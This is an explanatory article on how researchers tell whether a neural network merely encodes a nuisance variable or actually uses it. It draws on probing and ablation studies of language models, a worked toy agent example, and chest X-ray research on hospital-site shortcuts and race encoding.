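# Encoded versus used: does a decodable nuisance variable show that an agent relies on a confound?

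## What is the difference between encoding a variable and using it?

A neural network trained on one task usually carries information about many other things in its internal activity. A network that looks for disease in chest X-rays may carry information about the patient's race or the hospital that took the scan, and a game-playing agent may carry information about which level it is in. The network *encodes* such a variable if a much simpler program can predict the variable from the network's internal activity. It *uses* the variable if changing the activity that carries this information would change its output. Encoding is easy to demonstrate, but demonstrating use requires an experiment on the network itself, and researchers have often inferred use from encoding alone.

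The difference matters most when the variable should not affect the output but happened to correlate with the right answer in the training data. A network that uses such a variable can do very well in training and then fail where the correlation no longer holds. Merely encoding the variable does not cause this failure. Neuroscientists also have to distinguish encoding from use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode a seen object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

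### Activations and probes

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers into another list, and these intermediate numbers are the network's activations (also called its hidden state or its representation). Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that the last layer of an image classifier, the prediction layer, gives each feature in the layer before it a weight and adds up the weighted features to output, for example, the probability of disease. A feature whose weight is zero can still be read from the earlier layer, but it has no effect on that output.

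A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a network whose weights they hold fixed. Most probes are linear. If h is the list of activations, a linear probe outputs σ(θ·h + b), where θ and b are learned and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The list θ defines a direction in activation space, and the probe's output depends only on how far h lies along it. If the probe scores well, the property can be decoded from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that this information may still be "leftover" from earlier processing and not used by any later layer.

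Accuracy is often a poor way to score a probe. *Why2Speak* (2026) probes an action policy that can intervene or abstain. Only about 13% of its evaluation cases contain an opportunity to intervene, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right about 87% of the time. The paper therefore uses AUROC as its main measure. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a probe that always answers "no" scores 0.5, the same as chance.

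Every such score also needs a baseline. The simplest is the score from always guessing the more common label. A stricter baseline accounts for what the probe learns by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) assigns each word type a random label and trains the probe to predict it. The network doesn't encode these random labels, so the probe has to learn them itself. The gap between the probe's scores on the real property and on the random labels, called selectivity, is therefore the evidence about the network. In the paper's part-of-speech tests, linear and bilinear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes with similar accuracy.

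*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines a representation as encoding a variable if the two share more than some minimum of mutual information, whether or not anything reads the variable out. It defines decodability relative to a family of readouts and a tolerance for error, so a nonlinear probe may decode a variable that a linear one can't. It treats use as a property of the model, not of the representation. Since mutual information is hard to measure in a layer with hundreds of dimensions, "encoded" in practice nearly always means that a stated probe beat a stated baseline.

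### Confounds and agents

A nuisance variable is a property of the input or the situation that the task does not call for, such as the hospital that took an X-ray. It becomes a confound if it was correlated with the right answer during training. If one hospital mostly scans very sick patients, for example, a network can score well by recognising that hospital's images rather than signs of disease. Researchers call relying on a confound this way a shortcut.

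An agent is a system that observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. The policy is the part that chooses the action, and π(a | h) is the probability that it chooses action a given the activations h. Many agents also have a value function, which predicts future reward and often shares most of its layers with the policy.

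Two kinds of nuisance variable are especially relevant to agents, environment identity and reward correlates. Environment identity is which level, simulator, site or kind of situation the agent is in. If a robot learns in two simulators, one with blue floors and one with grey, it can tell from the floor colour which simulator it is in, even though the task never requires it to know. A reward correlate is a feature that accompanied reward in training but was not what the reward was meant to promote. If a delivery robot is rewarded for putting parcels on the correct shelf, and a green lamp happened to be lit above that shelf throughout training, the lamp is a reward correlate. Moving the lamp would show whether the robot had learned to go to the lamp or to the shelf, since both would produce the same behaviour in training.

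### Three claims about one variable

Let e be a nuisance variable that is either +1 or −1. We split the activations h into h_e, the part that carries e, and r, the rest.

The weakest claim is that e is **encoded**, meaning that a probe trained on h predicts e on new cases better than a suitable baseline does. This claim does not refer to the policy.

The next is that e is **used**. This compares the probability of an action under two settings of the same component:

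Δ(r) = π(right | r, h_e = +1) − π(right | r, h_e = −1).

If Δ(r) differs from zero in situations the agent actually meets, the policy uses e. The experimenter holds r fixed and sets h_e directly, rather than waiting for both values to occur naturally. The definition uses action probabilities because a change in predicted reward does not show that the policy uses e. If rewards are higher in the blue simulator, a good value function should depend on the floor colour even when the best action does not.

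The strongest claim is that the agent **relies on e as a confound**. This means that the average reward J is lower where e no longer correlates with the rewarded action than where it does, and that the agent's use of e accounts for the drop. The second condition is needed because new situations can be harder for other reasons. One way to test it is to hold h_e at a neutral value in both settings and see whether the gap in J closes.

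### Two agents with the same probe result

Suppose the robot is in a corridor with a goal at one end. Let g be +1 if the goal is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and let e be +1 in the blue simulator and −1 in the grey one. Both values of each variable are equally common, but g and e are equal in 90% of training cases, so the goal is mostly on the right in the blue simulator and mostly on the left in the grey one. The robot's hidden state is just the pair (g, e). It goes right with probability σ(w_g·g + w_e·e) and earns a reward of 1 for going to the goal side and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is the share of correct moves.

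Agent A has weights (4, 0). Agent B has weights (2, 2).

A probe reads e perfectly in both agents, since e is simply the second number. In fact no probe of any kind could tell A from B from their hidden states, because those are identical; the difference is entirely in what the next step does with them. (The right baseline in this example is also not 50%. An agent whose hidden state held only g would let a probe guess e correctly in 90% of training cases, by answering "same as g". A probe for e has to beat 90% there, or face test cases in which g and e are independent.)

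Setting e directly shows that agent B uses it and agent A does not. When the goal is on the right, agent B goes right with probability σ(4) = 98.2% if e is set to +1 and σ(0) = 50% if e is set to −1, a difference of 48.2 points. The difference is the same when the goal is on the left (50% against 1.8%). For agent A, the difference is exactly zero. In training, agent A goes right in 88.6% of blue cases and 11.4% of grey ones because it follows the goal, which is usually on the right in the blue simulator. Observation alone would wrongly suggest that agent A depends strongly on the simulator.

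The rewards look like this.

| Share of correct moves | Training: g = e in 90% of cases | g and e independent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, intact | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Agent A, e set to zero | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Agent B, intact | 93.4% | 74.1% |
| Agent B, e set to zero | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Agent A's figure is σ(4) everywhere. Its weight on e is zero, so neither the correlation nor the value of e affects the figure.

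Agent B's accuracy depends on whether g and e agree. When they agree, its weights add up to 4 in favour of the goal side and it is correct 98.2% of the time. When they disagree, the weights cancel and it chooses at random, so it is correct 50% of the time. In training, g and e agree 90% of the time, which gives an accuracy of 0.9 × 98.2% + 0.1 × 50% = 93.4%. When e is independent of g, they agree half the time and accuracy falls to 74.1%.

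Setting e to zero is an ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component to see what changes. It leaves agent B with 2g, and σ(2) = 88.1%. This figure is the same in training and under independence because the calculation no longer depends on e, so the 19.3-point gap between the two settings disappears. Agent B therefore relies on e. Removing e does not turn agent B into agent A, because agent B learned only half as much weight on the goal.

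Zeroing e lowers agent B's performance by 5.3 points in training but raises it by 14.0 points when g and e are independent. Someone who measured the effect only in training might conclude that e is a useful input.

An agent can also use a variable without relying on it. Suppose a third agent has weights (3, 1) and always takes the action it rates more probable. Changing e moves its probability of the correct action between 98.2% and 88.1%, so it uses e by the definition. But the correct action is always the more probable one, so the agent makes no mistakes in training or under independence. If it instead samples actions according to those probabilities, it scores 97.2% in training and 93.1% under independence, so it relies on e slightly. Reliance is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the whole system, including the rule that turns probabilities into actions.

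### The same gaps in trained networks

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) shows that a network can encode a variable its task gave it no reason to learn. The networks were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, because it never varied. A probe for tense nevertheless scored between 78% and 83%, against a baseline of 50%, and did about as well on networks trained on the same quantity of ordinary text. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. On networks that started from random vectors, the probe scored 61% to 63%, still above the baseline. The experiment does not quite show that the outputs ignore tense, because Ravichander and colleagues did not intervene on the activations in these tests.

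In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) intervened on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. They then deleted the directions that carried this information, one after another, until linear probes scored close to that baseline. BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. When they did the same with detailed part-of-speech information, which a probe had decoded with 89.5% accuracy, word prediction fell from 94.1% to 12.3%. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 56.5%. Probes could decode both kinds of information well, but deleting them had very different effects on word prediction. The null result for phrases applies to the layer where they intervened, and Elazar and colleagues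 suggest that BERT may have used the information in earlier layers.

The gap between encoding and use can also show up on a single trial. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports cases in which a model output the wrong value, while a probe on its final layer recovered the right one with 73.9% accuracy, 37 times the chance level. The paper's description of the right value as "present but not used" slightly overstates the evidence, because a probe cannot rule out that the value pushed the output in the right direction but was outweighed by a stronger signal for another value.

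It is tempting to think that at least the reverse inference is safe: if a probe fails, the network cannot be using the variable. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, give the argument for it. Later layers cannot create information about the input that earlier layers have lost, so a property that affects the output must be extractable from what those layers receive. Extractability is therefore necessary for use, though not sufficient. But *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a case that seems to go the other way. In image networks trained to count objects, replacing the activations at object positions in the middle layers flipped the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count there. (In the final layer it was the other way round: the count was easy to read at those positions, and replacing them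 did nothing.)

Both can be true because the argument from lost information concerns the best possible readout of everything that reaches the later layers, whereas an actual probe has a limited form and reads from one place. The middle-layer activations may also carry the ingredients of the count but not yet the count itself. A failed probe is therefore some evidence against use, and the evidence is stronger the more closely the probe resembles what the network does next. Glocker and colleagues also treat a positive probe as necessary but not sufficient. This is fairly well justified for their X-ray models, because the probe replaces the prediction layer and, like that layer, takes a weighted sum of the same features.

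### The variable and the direction

The definition of use refers to "the part of the activations that carries e", which assumes that there is one such part and that the experimenter knows where it is. Both assumptions hold in the corridor example. In a trained network, the experimenter has a direction that a probe found, and whether the policy depends on that direction is a different question from whether it depends on the floor colour in the world.

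*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a network stores a variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second copy without any loss. The network's performance collapses if its next step reads the first copy and is unchanged if it reads the second. Since y is still in the activations either way, neither result shows whether the network could do without it. In the corridor, an agent with hidden state (g, e, e) and weights (2, 0, 2) behaves exactly like agent B. Deleting the first copy of e doesn't change the agent's actions, which might suggest that it doesn't rely on e. But repainting the floor changes both copies, and its actions change too.

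Lasri and colleagues found something close to this in BERT. The task was to pick "goes" or "go" to match the subject, which requires using grammatical number. At the position of the subject noun, deleting the directions that encoded number in nouns hurt performance, but deleting the directions that encoded number in verbs did not. BERT encodes number in different directions for nouns and verbs, so an experimenter who had deleted only the verb directions at the noun would have reported that number did not matter there.

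A probe direction can also be too broad, combining features that strongly affect the model's answer with features that affect it much less. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) took a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the activations into 16,384 learned features. Deleting the whole probe direction flipped the model's true-or-false answer on 18.1% of statements, so the direction did matter. Removing features that ranked high for both alignment with the probe and influence on the answer flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. These results come from one model, one layer and one task, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

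The corridor shows how ablating a direction that is too broad can make an agent seem to rely on a variable it ignores. A common way to build a probe is to subtract the average hidden state when e is −1 from the average when e is +1, and use the difference as the direction. In training, g averages 0.8 when e is +1 and −0.8 when e is −1, because the two agree 90% of the time. The difference therefore points along (0.8, 1), which mixes g with e. This probe decodes e perfectly, because 0.8g + e always has the same sign as e. But deleting that direction from agent A, which gives e no weight, cuts its share of correct moves in training from 98.2% to 65.6%, because the ablation also removes most of the goal signal. If the experimenter builds the same probe from cases in which g and e are independent, g averages zero for both values of e, the direction is (0, 1), and deleting it leaves agent A at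 98.2%.

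## What was found when hospital site and race proved readable from X-rays?

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers found that neural networks could identify two nuisance variables from chest X-rays with great accuracy, the hospital that took the image and the patient's race. They also found good evidence that diagnostic networks used the hospital site. They showed that a diagnostic network encoded race and argued that this alone was cause for alarm.

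### Hospital site and pneumonia

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software for Mount Sinai also counted cases where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

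The researchers trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency department images with no errors in 6,254 test images. They noticed only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one department's images had inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common among inpatients (41.1%) than among emergency patients (32.8%).

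Some clues to the hospital were obvious, such as the metal token technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

These results show that the images contain information about the site, but not whether a pneumonia network uses it. They are not probe results in the usual sense, because Zech and colleagues trained the site classifiers separately to identify the site. A pneumonia network could in principle discard all the information that the site classifiers use.

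The pneumonia networks' scores are more informative. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also scored much lower when tested on each hospital separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

This is probably because AUROC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. In the pooled test set, nearly three quarters of those pairs match a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai with a pneumonia-free image from NIH, so a network can get most pairs right by ranking Mount Sinai images higher. Zech and colleagues tested a model that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. It scored 0.861, but it could not distinguish between patients within a single hospital because it gave them all the same score.

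Networks trained at only one hospital also did worse at some other hospitals. The NIH network fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH, though neither was significantly worse in Indiana. These networks can't have learned that one hospital has more pneumonia than another, because each was trained at only one. The new hospital may have had sicker patients or different labelling rules, or the network may have relied on a confound inside its own hospital, such as the ward scanner. A drop at a new hospital is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a network relies on site.

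### Setting the pneumonia rate by site

Zech and colleagues then ran an experiment that comes much closer to showing that a model uses hospital site. They assembled five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, new images from both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
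|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A classifier could identify the hospital from the images about equally well in all five cohorts, but the hospital predicts pneumonia better in some cohorts than in others. Ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUROC of 0.5 in the balanced cohort and about 0.76 in a cohort with pneumonia rates of 9.9% at one hospital and 0.1% at the other. As site became more predictive, the pneumonia networks scored higher on the two training hospitals, whichever hospital had the higher rate. In Indiana, the networks trained on unbalanced cohorts scored lower than the one trained on the balanced cohort. We would expect these results if the networks used site whenever it helped, and they are hard to explain if the networks ignored it.

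The gain at the training hospitals is better established than the loss in Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819) and the most extreme Mount Sinai cohort (0.552 to 0.730). Changing the rates also changes where the network's examples of pneumonia come from. In the extreme cohorts, 99% come from one hospital, which could account for part of the loss in Indiana.

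Hospital sites also differ in several ways at once, including their scanners, image processing and how ill their patients are. Zech and colleagues say their main limitation is that they could not tell which of these factors biased the networks. They also changed the training data rather than the activations of a finished network, so the experiment shows that training tends to produce networks that use site, but not which part of the network does so.

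### COVID-19 detectors at new hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups reported networks that could detect the disease from chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks and tested them on images from other hospitals. Their first dataset followed a common design of the time. The positive images came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and websites, and the negative images came from NIH, so any feature that distinguished the two sources also separated positive from negative images. The second was meant to be less confounded, with positive and negative images from a single region of Spain.

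Networks trained on either dataset did almost perfectly on new images from the same dataset but poorly on images from the other. DeGrave and colleagues report that AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Since chance is 0.5, the networks lost about half of their above-chance performance in the first case and 60% in the second.

The study tested several other explanations for the drop. The drop also occurred with simpler networks and with stricter labels, which counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The stricter labels matter because images chosen for publication probably show unusually clear disease, which would make the first dataset easier.

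To find out what the COVID-19 detectors were responding to, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the image edges and the diaphragm. The researchers also trained a generative adversarial network to turn COVID-negative images into convincing positive ones and the reverse. It changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but also altered markers and image borders. The detectors reliably assigned the altered images to the new class. Since the real signs of disease and the shortcuts changed together, this result doesn't show how much each contributed.

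Editing one feature at a time separates the features a network uses from those it only encodes. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% in the negative image, and fell from nearly 100% to 98.7% in the positive one, which is still a large change in log-odds. Both shifts were much larger than those from 1,000 control swaps of random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the predicted odds, though the network still classified the image as negative.

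These edits are counterfactual tests because they change only a nuisance variable and leave the patient's lungs the same. They are direct evidence that the networks used the markers, at least in the images tested. Together with the loss of performance at other hospitals, they are strong evidence that the networks relied on confounds.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that good performance at a new hospital would not have ruled out shortcuts. A network can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, at hospitals it has never seen. If such a feature correlates with COVID-19 at both the training hospitals and the new one, the shortcut still works and external testing does not reveal it.

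### Race

Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and from 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT, including tests on data from other hospitals. It was 0.81 for mammograms, for which they had one dataset. Radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from such images.

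The researchers found no simple explanation for how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, disease labels with at most 0.61, breast density with 0.54, and breast density combined with age with 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Networks still predicted race well among patients with no disease finding (about 0.94), and after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density (0.94 to 0.96).

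The result for a network trained on data with equal disease distribution is less clear. The network scored 0.75, which may mean that disease contributes something, or only that balancing the data left fewer images to learn from. The tests rule out each recorded variable as a full explanation, but a body-mass index or a list of diagnoses only crudely summarizes what an X-ray shows. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of such features could be partly responsible.

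They then degraded the images. Networks still predicted race well after a filter had removed the coarse structure and left only fine detail, even though the radiologists on the team could not recognise the resulting pictures as X-rays. Images of 160 × 160 pixels gave an AUROC above 0.95, and even 4 × 4 pixels gave slightly more than chance. Added noise lowered the score to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72. In most cases, networks predicted race nearly as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that developers probably can't make a network "colour-blind" by removing the relevant part of the image, because the information is nearly everywhere in it.

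The researchers trained all of these networks to predict race. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the study, also tests whether a network trained to find disease encodes race. The researchers trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze it and trained a probe to predict race from its last layer of features. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.86 for Black patients. Networks trained directly on race scored 0.97 to 0.98 on the same collection, so the disease network had kept much of the information about race but perhaps not all of it.

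This result is the most relevant to the dispute, although the 2022 paper leaves it out of its table of experiments. The test compares the score only with chance. The network started from weights trained on ordinary photographs, and probing those original weights would have shown how much of the score came from learning about disease.

### From "can be read" to "may be used"

Gichoya and colleagues write that the ability to predict race is "itself not the issue of importance". Their concern is that diagnostic networks could use race to make decisions, and make more mistakes for some groups as a result. The argument has five steps:

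1. X-rays contain information that predicts race. The dedicated networks show this very clearly.
2. A network trained to detect disease keeps some of this information. The frozen-feature test supports this for one network and one dataset.
3. Race correlates with the disease labels, so a network could reduce its training error by using it. The evidence here is modest, since the labels predicted race with an AUROC of at most 0.61.
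4. The disease network's output depends on the information about race. **Neither version of the study tests this.**
5. That dependence causes worse diagnoses for some groups. This can only be true if the output depends on race in the first place.

Both versions nevertheless draw conclusions about whether models use race information. Banerjee and colleagues infer from the frozen-feature test that networks are likely to pick up cues to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making". The 2022 paper notes that the study did not establish any new disparities, but a few sentences later concludes that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes.

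The support for that conclusion comes from earlier work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who found that chest X-ray networks wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients. Use of race would explain such a gap, but so would less accurate labels for some groups, or differences in how advanced the disease was when patients had their X-rays. A network could therefore show this disparity, and a probe could decode race from it, even if the network does not use race to make its predictions.

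The evidence that models used the variable is stronger for hospital site than for race because researchers intervened. Zech and colleagues changed how well site predicted pneumonia, and DeGrave and colleagues changed the markers in the image. Neither version of the race study contains a comparable experiment, though Glocker and colleagues, and others after them, later took up that step. Race was also less useful for predicting disease. Hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.861 in the pooled data, far above any link between race and disease labels in the race study.

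Even so, there is a good argument for treating decodability itself as a warning. Training pushes a network to use anything that improves its predictions, and the work on hospital site shows that networks do use such features. If a disease network's last layer of features already encodes race, only the final weights have to change for the network to use it. Removing the information from the image seems impractical. A radiologist checking the diagnoses would also be unlikely to notice if a network used race, because radiologists can't see race in the image, whereas for a variable like hospital site a person can at least look at the scanner markings.

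This argument gives reason to think that use is more likely and harder to detect, and so worth testing for, but it doesn't show how often networks use race or how much harm results. Gichoya and colleagues mainly recommend that developers measure performance separately by race, sex and age, and that medical image datasets record patients' self-reported race to make this possible. This recommendation needs only the weaker claim, because such an audit would reveal unequal errors whether or not the network's use of race had caused them.

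## Do the X-ray models use the patient information they encode?

Gichoya and colleagues' argument depends on whether a disease network uses the information about race in its features to make diagnoses, which they did not test. More direct tests by several groups have since shown that some networks use the patient information they encode, most clearly age. The results for race are mixed. In one study, errors became more unequal as networks encoded race more strongly, while in another, removing information about race from the features barely reduced accuracy.

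### What a race probe measures

Glocker and colleagues examined the frozen-feature test behind the claim about race. They illustrate its weakness with coloured shapes that have two features, x₁ and x₂. One task is to tell blue shapes from orange ones, and the other is to tell crosses from circles. The tasks can be related in three ways:

1. Colour depends only on x₁ and shape only on x₂. A network trained on colour can drop x₂, so a probe for shape does badly.
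2. Colour and shape both depend on x₁ and x₂, but in different combinations, such as x₁ + x₂ for colour and x₁ − x₂ for shape. A network trained on colour has to keep both features, so a probe can predict shape perfectly, even though knowing the shape would not help to predict the colour.
3. Colour and shape go together, so nearly the same combination predicts both. A network that predicts colour then also predicts shape to some degree.

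A low probe score means the tasks are unrelated, as in the first case. A high score could come from the second case, where the network has no reason to use shape, or the third, where it may well use it.

Glocker and colleagues applied a race probe to four networks to see how easily it scores well. They used the same X-rays as Gichoya and colleagues, from a Stanford collection called CheXpert.

| Network whose features the probe read | AUROC, White patients | AUROC, Asian patients | AUROC, Black patients |
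|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The photograph network was never trained on X-rays, so it can't have learned to pick out race from medical images. Its general-purpose features still carried enough information for a probe to predict race, and even a network with random weights preserved much of that information. The disease network's score is therefore no evidence that learning to detect disease made the network encode race any better. But the disease network might still use race information, since its original last layer could put weight on the features that carry it, wherever those features came from.

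Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs that race and disease are related in the third way. They trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together. If race helped with diagnosis, this network might have detected disease better than the disease-only network, but its AUROC was 0.86 for the two labels they analysed, against 0.87. This result is hard to interpret because the disease-only network might already have been using race. Glocker and colleagues think that unlikely, because a probe on the disease-only network predicted race with an AUROC about 0.17 lower than the joint network's, but a network could use race even if it encodes it imperfectly.

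Glocker and colleagues also examined the directions along which the features varied most. In the disease-only network, patients of different races and sexes differed little along the direction that best separated healthy from ill patients. But the network's output for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was distributed differently for Black patients. They found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but warn that their methods could miss a weak link.

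### Use and unequal performance

A difference in outputs or errors between groups does not by itself show that a network uses group membership. Suppose a network gives each patient a score and diagnoses disease if the score is above zero. In group 1, scores are normally distributed around +1 for ill patients and around −1 for healthy patients, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Group 2 could have almost twice as many missed diagnoses for at least two reasons.

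| Case | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients wrongly diagnosed | AUROC within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.92 |
| Group 2, if the network recognises the group and subtracts 0.5 from every score | 30.9% | 6.7% | 0.92 |
| Group 2, if the network ignores the group but the signs of disease are half as clear | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.76 |

If the network subtracts 0.5 from the score of every patient in a group, it uses group membership, but the AUROC within the group stays the same because the patients' ranking doesn't change. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) deliberately built networks like this by adding a fixed amount to every female patient's score, and they point out that this cannot change the AUROC within either sex. Conversely, if the signs of disease are less clear in one group, perhaps because the scans are poorer, the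 AUROC for that group falls even if the network ignores group membership.

Using a patient's group can even remove a difference in error between groups. For example, if a scanner lowered every score in group 2 by 0.5, a network that recognised the group and added 0.5 back would make equal errors in both groups.

Differences between the patients can also create a gap. Glocker and colleagues set one threshold for everyone, so that the network wrongly labelled 20% of the X-rays that did show a finding as "no finding". The rate was 23% for Black patients and 20% for White patients in CheXpert, and 25% and 19% in MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. But Black patients in these collections were younger on average and had different rates of disease. When the researchers resampled the test sets to match the groups on age and disease rates, the rates of wrong labels were 20% for both groups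 in CheXpert, and 21% for Black patients and 20% for White patients in MIMIC-CXR. So most of the gap came from the mix of patients in the test sets, and use of race could explain little of it.

The disparity for pleural effusion remained. In the resampled CheXpert test set, the network detected 72% of effusions in Black patients, 78% in White patients and 80% in Asian patients. The AUROC was also lowest for Black patients, at 0.85 against 0.87 and 0.88, so a uniform lowering of their scores can't be the whole explanation. In MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients than for White patients (0.90 against 0.89), but the network correctly diagnosed fewer effusions in Black patients and also gave them fewer false diagnoses. The network would produce this pattern if it recognised race and lowered Black patients' scores, but also if Black patients had milder effusions and those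 without an effusion had fewer other illnesses. Glocker and colleagues also mention inaccurate labels, which resampling can't correct.

The disparities were larger for a foundation model, a network trained on a large collection of images so that others can build on its features. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) compared one with the ordinary disease network in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*. Along the three directions most related to disease, 10 of 12 comparisons between sexes and races showed significant differences in the foundation model's features, against 4 of 12 in the disease network's. Detectors built on the foundation model performed 10.7% to 11.6% below their average on pleural effusion in Black patients. The foundation model had both stronger encoding and larger disparities, but the two networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison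 can't show that one caused the other.

### Changing how strongly a network encodes age or race

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied how strongly networks encoded a patient's age and checked whether unfairness changed with it. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion, with a second output that predicted age. During training, they multiplied the correction signal from the age output by a chosen factor before it reached the layers the two outputs shared. A positive factor trains those layers to encode age, and a negative one trains them to discard it. They trained five networks with each of 25 factors, for a total of 125.

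They then froze each network and trained a linear probe to predict age from its features. The probe's average error ranged from close to 6.4 years, the error of a network trained only to predict age, to about 13.6 years, the error from guessing the average age every time. For an ordinary effusion network, the probe's error was 11.9 years.

To measure unfairness, Brown and colleagues estimated how quickly the network's rates of true and false positives changed with patients' age. If s is the average size of the two slopes, the disparity per decade of age is about e^(10s) − 1. An s of 0.01 gives a disparity of 10.5%.

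The researchers repeated the experiment with three training sets. In the original set, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without. For the biased set, the researchers removed older patients without effusion and younger patients with it until the difference was 11.2 years. For the balanced set, they removed patients until the ages roughly matched.

In the biased set, networks that encoded age more strongly tended to be less fair. The rank correlation between the probe's error and unfairness was −0.668 (negative because a larger error means weaker encoding). The correlation was weaker in the original data, at −0.224, and not significant in the balanced data.

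Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with a probe error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, the disparity averaged 1.6% per decade for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data. Similarly, the two agents in the corridor gave the same probe result but behaved differently. Brown and colleagues measured unequal errors and did not directly measure whether the networks used age. But weakening the encoding of age roughly halved the unfairness in the networks trained on biased data, which is good evidence that their errors depended on the age information.

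When the same method was applied to race and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in CheXpert X-rays, unfairness rose with race encoding (correlation 0.469). Some networks that encoded race less were fairer and no less accurate. This is the best evidence in these studies that a diagnostic network used race.

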